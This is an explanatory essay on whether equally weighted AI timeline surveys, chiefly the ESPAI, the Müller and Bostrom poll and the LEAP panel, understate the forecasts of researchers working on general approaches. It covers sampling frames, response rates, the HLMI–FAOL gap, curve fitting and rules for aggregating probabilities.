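# Do averaged AI timeline forecasts give too little weight to researchers in a few general approaches?

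## What timeline surveys ask, and what the dilution claim says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters usually express it as a set of probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. These forecasts matter to governments, companies and safety researchers because they indicate how much time is left to prepare. One way to get such a forecast is to ask many AI researchers and combine their answers.

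The longest-running timeline survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues and weights all responses equally. If human-level AI arrives through one very general line of research, the few people working on it may know the most about the date, and equal weighting dilutes their forecasts. But people may join such a line of research because they already expect fast progress, in which case their early dates should get less weight.

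### How a survey gets a forecast out of a respondent

Each respondent supplies three points on a probability curve. In the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated in how many years human-level AI would be that likely to exist. The other half were given three dates, 10, 20 and 40 years away, and estimated the probability for each. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. A headline date of 2047 means that the averaged curve reaches 50% in that year, though individual answers vary widely on both sides of it.

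The two forms of the question produce different answers, even though both ask for points on the same curve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that respondents who filled in years reached even odds 17 years out, while those who filled in probabilities reached them 34 years out. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the same effect in the first round. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, and averaged the two.

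Many respondents are probably working out an answer on the spot, since people with a settled forecast would not double it when the form of the question changed. This matters to the argument about who "knows" the date, because a typical respondent may know little about it.

### Two descriptions of the finish line

AI Impacts describes machines overtaking people in two ways, and puts one description to some respondents and the other to the rest.

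High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without a major negative disruption. They are also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so they estimate when such machines could exist, whether or not any firm has bought them. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues say they wanted to capture the common notion of "general AI", as opposed to narrow systems that do one thing. Their definition is more demanding than that of an earlier survey, which asked only for a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. A less demanding definition should produce earlier dates, so results from surveys with different definitions are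 not directly comparable.

An occupation is fully automatable when somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which this is true of every occupation. The instructions about juries and feasibility apply here too.

In October 2023, the averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The answers came from the same pool of researchers in the same few weeks, with 1,714 answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event. Their order is also odd. A job is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

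Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the question blocks. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and the FAOL question came at the end of a series. Before answering it, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. The first difference seems too weak to explain much of the gap, since respondents would have to be fairly confident of a very long disruption for it to add 69 years. The second is more plausible, because someone who has just imagined a machine surgeon and tried to think of the last job to be automated has harder cases in mind than someone who has read the words "every task".

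Another possibility is that the word "automation" makes people think of machines already at work in the economy, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it.

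The same report attributes only part of the disagreement over dates to definitions. People in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions. But because the HLMI–FAOL gap is so large, anyone who claims that a group of researchers knows more about "the date" has to say which event they mean. Someone who trains large language models might be well placed to predict when machines will handle every task done at a desk, but no better placed than anyone else to predict when they will be able to wire a house.

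### The headline dates so far

| Survey round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the first three rows come from Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper. AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The two dates for that round come from a press account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian financial news outlet Portfolio. Portfolio also gives 2059 for the 2022 round, a year earlier than the journal paper does, so the 2042 figure may also be off by about a year.

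The HLMI date moved one year earlier in the six years between the first two rounds, then thirteen years earlier in a single year, and five years earlier in the next. The forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to about 18. The FAOL date moved less regularly, 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which is another reason to treat it as less reliable than the HLMI date.

Anyone who answered "the early 2040s" in 2016 gave a much earlier date than the average at the time, but one close to the average now. This shift towards an early minority is only weak evidence for the dilution claim, because nobody has yet observed the arrival of HLMI and forecasters can just as easily move towards a mistaken minority.

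### General approaches and specialised subfields

A general approach is a line of research whose followers expect it to produce broad human-level ability. The clearest example today is the scaling of large neural networks. Researchers train ever larger models with more data and computing power, and expect this method to keep improving the models' writing, mathematics, programming and many other abilities together. A specialised subfield is an area of AI built around one kind of task or technique, such as speech recognition. Speech recognition researchers judge their systems by how accurately they transcribe speech, and even complete success would not show when a machine could run a restaurant kitchen.

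The dilution claim would have concerned a different small group of researchers in 2010 than it does now. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was a minority approach before about 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It later became the mainstream of the field. A headcount would have given its followers very little weight in 2010 but gives them a great deal at the same conferences today.

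The best candidates for today's small group are the researchers who train the largest models at the leading companies. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think the fourth round probably includes too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to choose whom to survey. If so, part of the dilution comes from sampling, before the forecasts are averaged.

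### The dilution claim and its rival

The dilution claim rests on three premises:

1. Few respondents work on general approaches.
2. Those few know more than the others about when human-level AI will arrive.
3. The rule for combining the answers gives them only their share of heads.

In a hypothetical panel of 100 researchers, ten work on a general approach and give a 60% chance of HLMI by a certain date, while the other ninety give 10%. The equally weighted average is (10 × 60 + 90 × 10) / 100 = 15%, five points higher than it would be without the ten. If the ten held half of the total weight, the average would be 35%.

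The third premise is true of the ESPAI, since the team averages the curves with equal weights. Whether the first is true depends on the year and on how one defines a general approach. Most of the argument is about the second. Averaging the panel to 15% is reasonable if the ten know no more than the ninety, but it loses information if they know a good deal more.

Some recent evidence bears indirectly on the second premise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Company heads are closer than most people to the scaling of large models, but they are not a sample of the researchers who do it, and a good record over 18 months may be weak evidence of accuracy about an event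 that the surveys place decades away.

The rival claim is that the ten give earlier dates because people who already expected human-level AI soon were more likely to join them. Someone who thinks it is ten years off has more reason to spend a career on an approach that promises it soon than someone who thinks it is fifty years off. The group would then lean early even if its members had learned nothing from the work. This effect, called selection optimism, would be a reason to discount the ten's forecasts or shift their dates later, whereas the dilution claim is that their forecasts should get more weight.

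Both claims predict that insiders will give earlier dates, so early dates alone can't help us choose between them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults in an October 2026 survey. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The staff may have seen things that the public has not, or people who expected such discoveries may have been the ones who applied for the jobs. Both explanations could be true, since a group can be better informed than its colleagues and still be biased towards early dates. Because the comparison is with the general public, it also doesn't show how far the staff differ from AI researchers elsewhere.

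### One event, or many reports

The assumption so far has been that all 100 panel members are forecasting the same event. If so, the ninety and the ten disagree about that event, and the only problem is how much each group knows.

On the other reading, many respondents report on their own subfield. A speech researcher asked when machines will do every task may answer based on how speech recognition has been going. The ninety low numbers would then mean that particular specialised routes look slow, and the ten high numbers that one general route looks quick. These reports do not contradict each other. If one successful route is enough to bring about HLMI, slow progress on the others is little evidence against the quick one, and averaging the reports does not estimate when HLMI will arrive.

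The wording favours the first reading, since the HLMI question covers every task and doesn't refer to the respondent's own field. Another part of the survey gives some reason to keep the second reading open. AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered since they joined it. The team then projected when the area would cover the rest at the same pace. If a researcher had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years, the projection would be twenty more. Grace and colleagues found a median projection of 19 years for the 2023 respondents, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL when they asked directly. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there and only 17% thought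 it had been faster in the first.

Nineteen and 24 are close, perhaps too close. HLMI requires every task, so it can't arrive until the slowest area is finished, and its date should fall well after a typical area's. Respondents may believe that all the areas will finish at about the same time, as they would if one general approach produced the progress in all of them. Or they may be judging every area by their own field. The FAOL answers fit the second explanation fairly well, because those respondents first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and shop staff, and they put the date 69 years later.

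## Who is surveyed, and how far the groups differ

The first premise of the dilution claim is that few respondents work on general approaches. Whether this is true depends on whom the surveyors invite and who answers. The list of people a survey could reach is called its sampling frame. If the frame is a list of conference authors, researchers who rarely publish have no chance of taking part. If it is the attendance list of a meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, most people on it will have some commitment to a general approach.

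### Polls at small meetings

The early polls are small, but they give some idea of how much the results depend on who is surveyed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several that came before its own. At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, the audience voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The audience included many prominent AI researchers, some of whom had attended the field's founding workshop there in 1956.

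Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled 21 participants at an AGI conference, who gave even odds that AI would do Nobel-level research by 2045. About four-fifths of the Dartmouth voters thought AI would simulate every aspect of intelligence only after 2056, or never. That is a higher bar than Nobel-level research, so the difference in questions explains some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

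In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at another meeting, many of whom had also been at the AGI conference. The median estimate for when human-level machine intelligence would arrive was 2050.

### The survey with the most AGI researchers

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They used the less demanding definition of HLMI mentioned earlier, which covers most professions instead of every task, and invited four groups.

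| Group | Invited | Replied | Share of all replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 42% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 25% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 17% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
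| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 15% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 100% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI participants made up 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who replied. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI meetings and announced the poll there, so the participants knew who was asking. Most of the Greek researchers presumably did not, and nine in ten of them did not reply. The AGI participants, the group that the dilution claim concerns, therefore had about twice the weight that the invitation list would have given them.

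The surplus of AGI participants seems to have brought the forecast forward by only two or three years. Weighting the four 50% medians by the number of replies gives an average of about 2045, and weighting them by the number of invitations gives about 2048. These are rough estimates because they average medians.

It is also unclear whether the AGI participants disagreed much with the most-cited authors. Their median year for a 50% chance is ten years earlier, but the two groups' medians for a 10% chance differ by only two years, and their mean years for a 50% chance are 2073 for the AGI participants and 2072 for the most-cited authors. The medians probably describe the typical member of each group better, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can raise a mean a lot. But the ten-year gap between the medians is not a firm result, since only 29 of the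 most-cited authors replied and the standard deviation in both groups is above 100 years.

Müller and Bostrom asked a question that bears more directly on the dilution claim than any in the later surveys. They gave respondents a list of research approaches and asked which might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. So people who believed in neural networks in 2012 did not, as a group, expect HLMI noticeably sooner than people who believed in something else. This is limited evidence against the idea that believing in a particular approach leads people to give early dates, because respondents did not necessarily work on the approaches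 they ticked, and those who ticked several did not single one out.

The answers also complicate the label "general-approach researcher". The groups mostly agreed about the approaches, and the one large exception was whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), which got 46% from the AGI participants and 0% from the most-cited authors. The AGI participants were aiming at general intelligence, but many had hopes for a route quite different from scaling neural networks. Giving AGI researchers extra weight in 2012 would have mostly meant favoring a commitment to generality, and only partly knowledge of the approach that later came to dominate the field.

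Müller and Bostrom also worried that sceptics had not taken part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They then pressed 28 people from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors who had not replied, and got three more answers. Both new answers from the most-cited authors were earlier than that group's median. That does not support the worry, though three answers can hardly settle it. They did not press the AGI participants who had not replied, because that group already seemed to them to lean away from scepticism.

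### Predictions that people chose to publish

A larger gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers appears in a different kind of data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, put together a collection of predictions that people had made in public. For AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, researchers sorted the people who made them into four groups and converted each statement to roughly the first year in which its author seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For statements made since 2000, the medians were:

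| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |
| All | 2042 |

The median AGI researcher expects human-level machines 18 years earlier than the median researcher in the rest of AI. AI Impacts found a gap of only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least sixty years between the least optimistic. AI as a whole contains people who expect human-level machines soon and people who expect them in the distant future, but few of the latter seem to work on AGI. That pattern is at least compatible with selection optimism.

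The futurists pose a problem for the dilution claim because they gave dates as early as the AGI researchers did, and presumably most of them had no laboratory experience of any approach. People evidently do not need inside knowledge to forecast early dates, although those who have it may also forecast them.

This collection has no sampling frame or response rate because nobody was invited to contribute. It includes only people who chose to publish a date, which researchers who think the date is unknowable rarely do. The predictions also span at least 12 years, so a prediction of 2033 could mean a wait of 32 years if made in 2001 or 21 years if made in 2012, and the groups may have made theirs at different times. The ten-year gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey is therefore better evidence than the 18-year gap here, even though it is statistically weak, because everyone in that survey answered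 the same question within a few months.

### Authors at the leading conferences

Later surveyors collect the names of everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year, look for their email addresses, and write to them. This way, the list of people to survey does not depend on who attends a meeting.

| Survey | Frame | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two venues | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
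| ESPAI 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two venues | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The two original venues are the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added ICLR, also a machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, but messages to 1,607 of those bounced. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts removed the 2024 replies of people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyze.

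A sampling frame like this gives every published author the same chance of selection, so a subfield with a thousand authors counts twenty times as much as one with fifty, however relevant either is to human-level AI. It also leaves out anyone who did not publish at those venues that year, which is why there is concern that it may miss staff at the largest AI companies.

The mix of researchers changes again because some groups reply less often than others. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had answered the 2023 survey and 589 who had not, and looked for public information about each person. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't. If 30% of the non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of the respondents would. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as people on the list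 generally, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, uneven response rates doubled the weight of the general-approach group. In the ESPAI they probably reduced that weight, because the researchers who train the largest models mostly work in industry. But "industry" also includes a great many people who don't train such models, so the 61% figure is not specific to frontier researchers.

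Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry about expert surveys, that selection may bring in too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues took steps to prevent this. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they offered $50 for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, which should attract people with no particular interest in the subject. The emails did link to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out what the survey was likely to ask.

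Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Only 7.6% said "a great deal". Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that enthusiasts and campaigners did not flood the survey, which seems right. But it is also some reason to doubt that the respondents know the date, since more than nine-tenths of the weight in the average belongs to people who said they had not thought about the question a great deal. The 7.6% are about as rare as the ten in the hypothetical panel of 100, though they are not necessarily the people who work on general approaches, since a roboticist may also have thought a great deal about timelines.

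### Differences within the ESPAI sample

The largest group difference that Grace and colleagues report is geographical. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. The Asian group makes up 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, or 39%. It gave significantly earlier dates than the North American group in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

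This gap is a useful comparison for the dilution claim because it is about as wide as the one between AGI participants and the most-cited authors in 2012–13. It is hard to see why studying in Beijing instead of Boston would teach someone much about when HLMI will arrive. The gap could reflect what people hear about AI or how they read the question. Whatever the cause, two groups of researchers can differ by about ten years without either having better information about the technology.

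Forecasts differed little by publication venue. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from the others by about three months on HLMI and by 6.3 years on FAOL, so adding four venues in 2023 did not cause the 13-year drop in the HLMI date. The comparison does not help much in judging whether researchers in general approaches forecast differently, because people who scale up language models and people who improve a robot hand's grip can publish at any of the six venues.

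Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field on the HLMI date. But they had only 50 to 60 people in each quarter of the citation ranking, and 36 to 65 in each quarter by experience. Because the answers vary so widely, samples of this size could easily miss a difference of several years. They also tested whether views on HLMI differed between industry and academia, by gender, or by the year people began their doctorates. Most of these factors had no significant association with those views, and industry is not among the exceptions they describe. So the shortage of industry respondents may not have changed the average much, if the industry staff who replied resemble those who didn't.

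The journal paper gives no separate forecasts for each area of research, which would be the most useful comparison here. Grace and colleagues used the question about respondents' areas only for their projections of progress, and they do not report whether, for example, people in natural language processing expected HLMI sooner than people in robotics. The anonymised data are public, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison if the files include the answers about areas. They would still need to sort the categories. As Grace and colleagues note, an "area" can be a method, such as reinforcement learning, or an outcome, such as speech recognition, and neither label shows whether somebody trains very large general models or small ones for a single purpose.

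Respondents don't seem to feel strongly that they belong to camps. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Individual forecasts range so widely that some of the 44% must disagree more than they think.

### A panel of chosen experts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The institute picks people for their standing in several fields, rather than from a meeting or a publication list, and surveys them every month. In its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute says it wants to map the full range of views among experts and the public because little earlier work had done so systematically.

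At the launch, the 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Of the industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They made up about 6% of all the experts, and some of them may not have been involved in training large models. More than half of the experts were economists or policy specialists, who may know a lot about how AI will affect wages or elections but are not the first people to ask about scaling. Two other groups answer the same questions. One is made up of 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in tournaments for predicting world events, and the other of about 1,400 members of the American public.

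*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. AGI here means a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

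The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

People can easily overlook the condition when they quote the 2050 figure. An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, is a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so the unconditional date is around 2057. This estimate combines medians from two questions and assumes a straight line between the two points, so it may be off by a few years. But it is better than 2050 for comparison with the ESPAI's dates for HLMI,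 which have no such condition.

The LEAP experts put AGI more than a decade later than the 2042 that ESPAI respondents gave for HLMI at the end of 2024, even though LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to achieve. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree adds some delay, as does requiring a product on the market. The mix of experts may also contribute, although the evidence from within the panel doesn't support this. In the first three rounds, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

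The industry group's forecasts did not stand out, which is a fairly serious problem for the assumption that people closer to the technology always expect it sooner. However, 56 of the group's 76 members worked outside the five leading companies, and the other 20 are too few to give a reliable separate result.

The Forecasting Research Institute has not published a comparable AGI date for the public, but it did ask all three groups when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters again gave an earlier date than the experts, though they are generalists who were not selected for working on AI.

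LEAP's first report also misworded one result. In the first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The report presented these figures as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios themselves.

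Readers objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote gives that candidate almost no chance of winning. In November 2025 the institute accepted the criticism and changed the text to describe the 23% as the share of panelists. People who quote LEAP as giving a 23% chance of rapid progress are using the old wording. The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panelists will say in future, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the same mistake does not arise.

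### Company leaders and the people who work for them

The earliest dates come from the heads of AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, puts their forecasts at two to five years. In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI said that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during the presidential term ending in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and in August 2025 gave five to ten years, possibly at the lower end.

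These dates are roughly twenty years earlier than the median expert's in LEAP, but they are not survey answers. Nobody gave the four men a common definition or asked them for a 10% and a 90% year, and they chose when to speak, as the people in the MIRI collection did. 80,000 Hours lists as an advantage that they can see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and as a drawback that they have money to raise.

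The same review includes forecasters from outside the companies, and their dates depend heavily on who takes part. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the combined forecast in February 2026 was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, under a definition that includes some robotics. In a 2022 survey that used the same definition, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. The Metaculus forecast came four years later, after ChatGPT's release, so the gap may not be due only to who took part. But 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, who may predict earlier dates for reasons unrelated to inside knowledge.

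No proper survey covers the researchers who work under the company heads. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) come closest in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement. The dilution claim would predict this split, which did not appear among the broader groups in LEAP. But the sample is small, and a view about explosive growth is not a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. The interviewees also disagreed about timelines, so frontier researchers may not share a single view.

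### Where the count is too high, too low or unknown

If a survey over- or underrepresents a group, the simple average of the forecast dates shifts by the error in that group's share of the sample multiplied by the gap in years between its dates and the other groups'. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI participants' share of the replies was about 22 percentage points higher than their share of the invitations, and their dates were eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. This accounts for the shift of two or three years. If the invitation list is the standard, the general-approach group had too much weight in that survey.

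Researchers who train the largest models almost certainly have too little weight in the recent ESPAI rounds, because their companies publish less and people in industry respond less often. Suppose they make up 5% of respondents and should make up 15%. If they expect HLMI ten years earlier than everyone else, correcting their share makes the average one year earlier. If the gap is as large as the one between company heads and LEAP's experts, the correction makes it two years earlier. These shares are invented, but the true ones would have to be very different for correcting them to move the date by a decade. A large effect would require a reason to give each of these researchers several times the weight of other researchers.

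There is no way to tell whether the MIRI collection under-represents a group, because nobody knows who could have published a prediction but did not. The leading companies' 6% share of the LEAP panel is small, but the institute never meant the panel to mirror the field. Whether 6% is too little depends on how much those 20 people know.

The weight the ESPAI gives to researchers in a few general approaches also depends on who counts as one. If everyone who works with large neural networks counts, the 2023 average of 2047 probably already reflected largely their own forecasts. If only the few teams that train frontier models count, an unknown number of their members took the survey, and no one has published their answers.

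## How individual answers become one forecast

Even a survey that reached every group in the right proportions could understate or overstate a minority's view, depending on how the team combines the answers. The team fits a curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Both steps involve choices, and those made in averaging matter a good deal to the claim that the forecast dilutes the minority's view.

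### From three numbers to a curve

A hypothetical respondent to the 2023 survey gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. Each figure is the median answer to the corresponding survey question.

The team cleans the data before using her answers. Grace and colleagues started with 17,793 answers about timing. They excluded 555 that gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and 568 that were incomplete. They also corrected obvious mistakes, such as "2033" in a box that asked for a number of years, and recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years. Small choices like these can slightly change the headline forecast. Some accounts give the 2022 round's date for HLMI as 2059 and others as 2060 because the team later changed its code and data cleaning, as Grace and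 colleagues explain in a preprint.

The respondent has not said how likely HLMI is by 2047, or by any date other than her three. To fill the gaps, the team fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. Two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, pick out one member of the family. The chance that HLMI arrives around t years from now is then proportional to

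t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

and adding up these chances from today to a given year gives the cumulative distribution (CDF), the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. The team looks for the k and θ that minimise

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where the p's are her three probabilities and the q's are the curve's values at the same dates. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years does well for her. It gives 10.2%, 50% and 88.4% at her three dates, and a 58% chance of HLMI by 2047.

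The curves fit other respondents' answers less well, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found, on an informal check, that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Under squared error, this is no worse than a ten-point miss in the middle of the scale, although it changes odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which penalises such misses much more heavily. It adds up −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. He also tried curves he designed to pass through all three points.

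Neither change affected the averaged forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The gamma curves misrepresent some individuals, but they do not cause the dilution of minority views in the average.

### The same question in two forms

The averaged curve reaches a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the half of respondents who filled in years, as she did, and after 34 years for the half who filled in probabilities. The gap is just as clear in the raw answers. The median respondent who filled in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. Among those who filled in probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

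AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so both halves of the sample should hold similar beliefs. Yet the 17-year gap between their forecasts is wider than the gap between respondents who studied in Asia and the rest. Anyone using the ESPAI data to compare researchers in general approaches with their colleagues would have to check that both groups answered the two forms in the same proportions.

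Grace and colleagues see framing effects this large as evidence that even the averaged answers are not an accurate guide, but they add that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other contexts.

Fixed dates have another weakness when respondents think an event is far off. For the FAOL question, respondents gave the chance at 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. Someone who gives those answers has not said when the chance reaches 50%, so the team has to extend her curve well past the last date in the question. The FAOL date of 2116 therefore depends partly on extrapolation. The last date in the HLMI question is even earlier, at 40 years, because of a mistake in the first survey that the team kept so that the rounds would match.

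### Three rules for combining probabilities

Once every respondent has a curve, the team takes the mean of their probabilities that HLMI will have arrived by a given year. Repeating this for every year produces the published curve. Grace and colleagues have used this method since the 2016 survey and call the result a "mixture" distribution.

The mean is only one possible aggregation rule, the formula that turns many forecasts into one. If n respondents give probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the same date, three common rules are:

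- the arithmetic mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n;
- the median, which is the middle value when the probabilities are in order, or halfway between the two middle values if n is even;
- the geometric mean of odds. Each probability becomes odds, o = p / (1 − p). The n odds multiplied together, raised to the power 1/n, give the combined odds O, and the combined probability is O / (1 + O).

In the hypothetical panel, ten people give a 60% chance of HLMI by a certain date and ninety give 10%. The mean is 15%. The median is 10%, because the 50th and 51st values in order are both 10%. For the geometric mean, 60% becomes odds of 1.5 and 10% becomes odds of 1/9, so the combined odds are

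(1.5¹⁰ × (1/9)⁹⁰)^(1/100) ≈ 0.144

and the combined probability is 0.144 / 1.144, or about 12.6%.

Changing how confident each side is shows how differently the rules behave:

| The ten give | The ninety give | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 19% | 10% | 21.6% |
| 60% | 1% | 6.9% | 1% | 1.6% |

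The mean weights the ten by their share of the panel. They are a tenth of it, so the mean rises by one point for every ten points they add to their forecast. Their answers don't affect the median, which would be 10% whether they gave 0% or 100%. The median would still be 10% if 49 of the 100 panelists gave 60%, but it would jump to 60% if 51 did.

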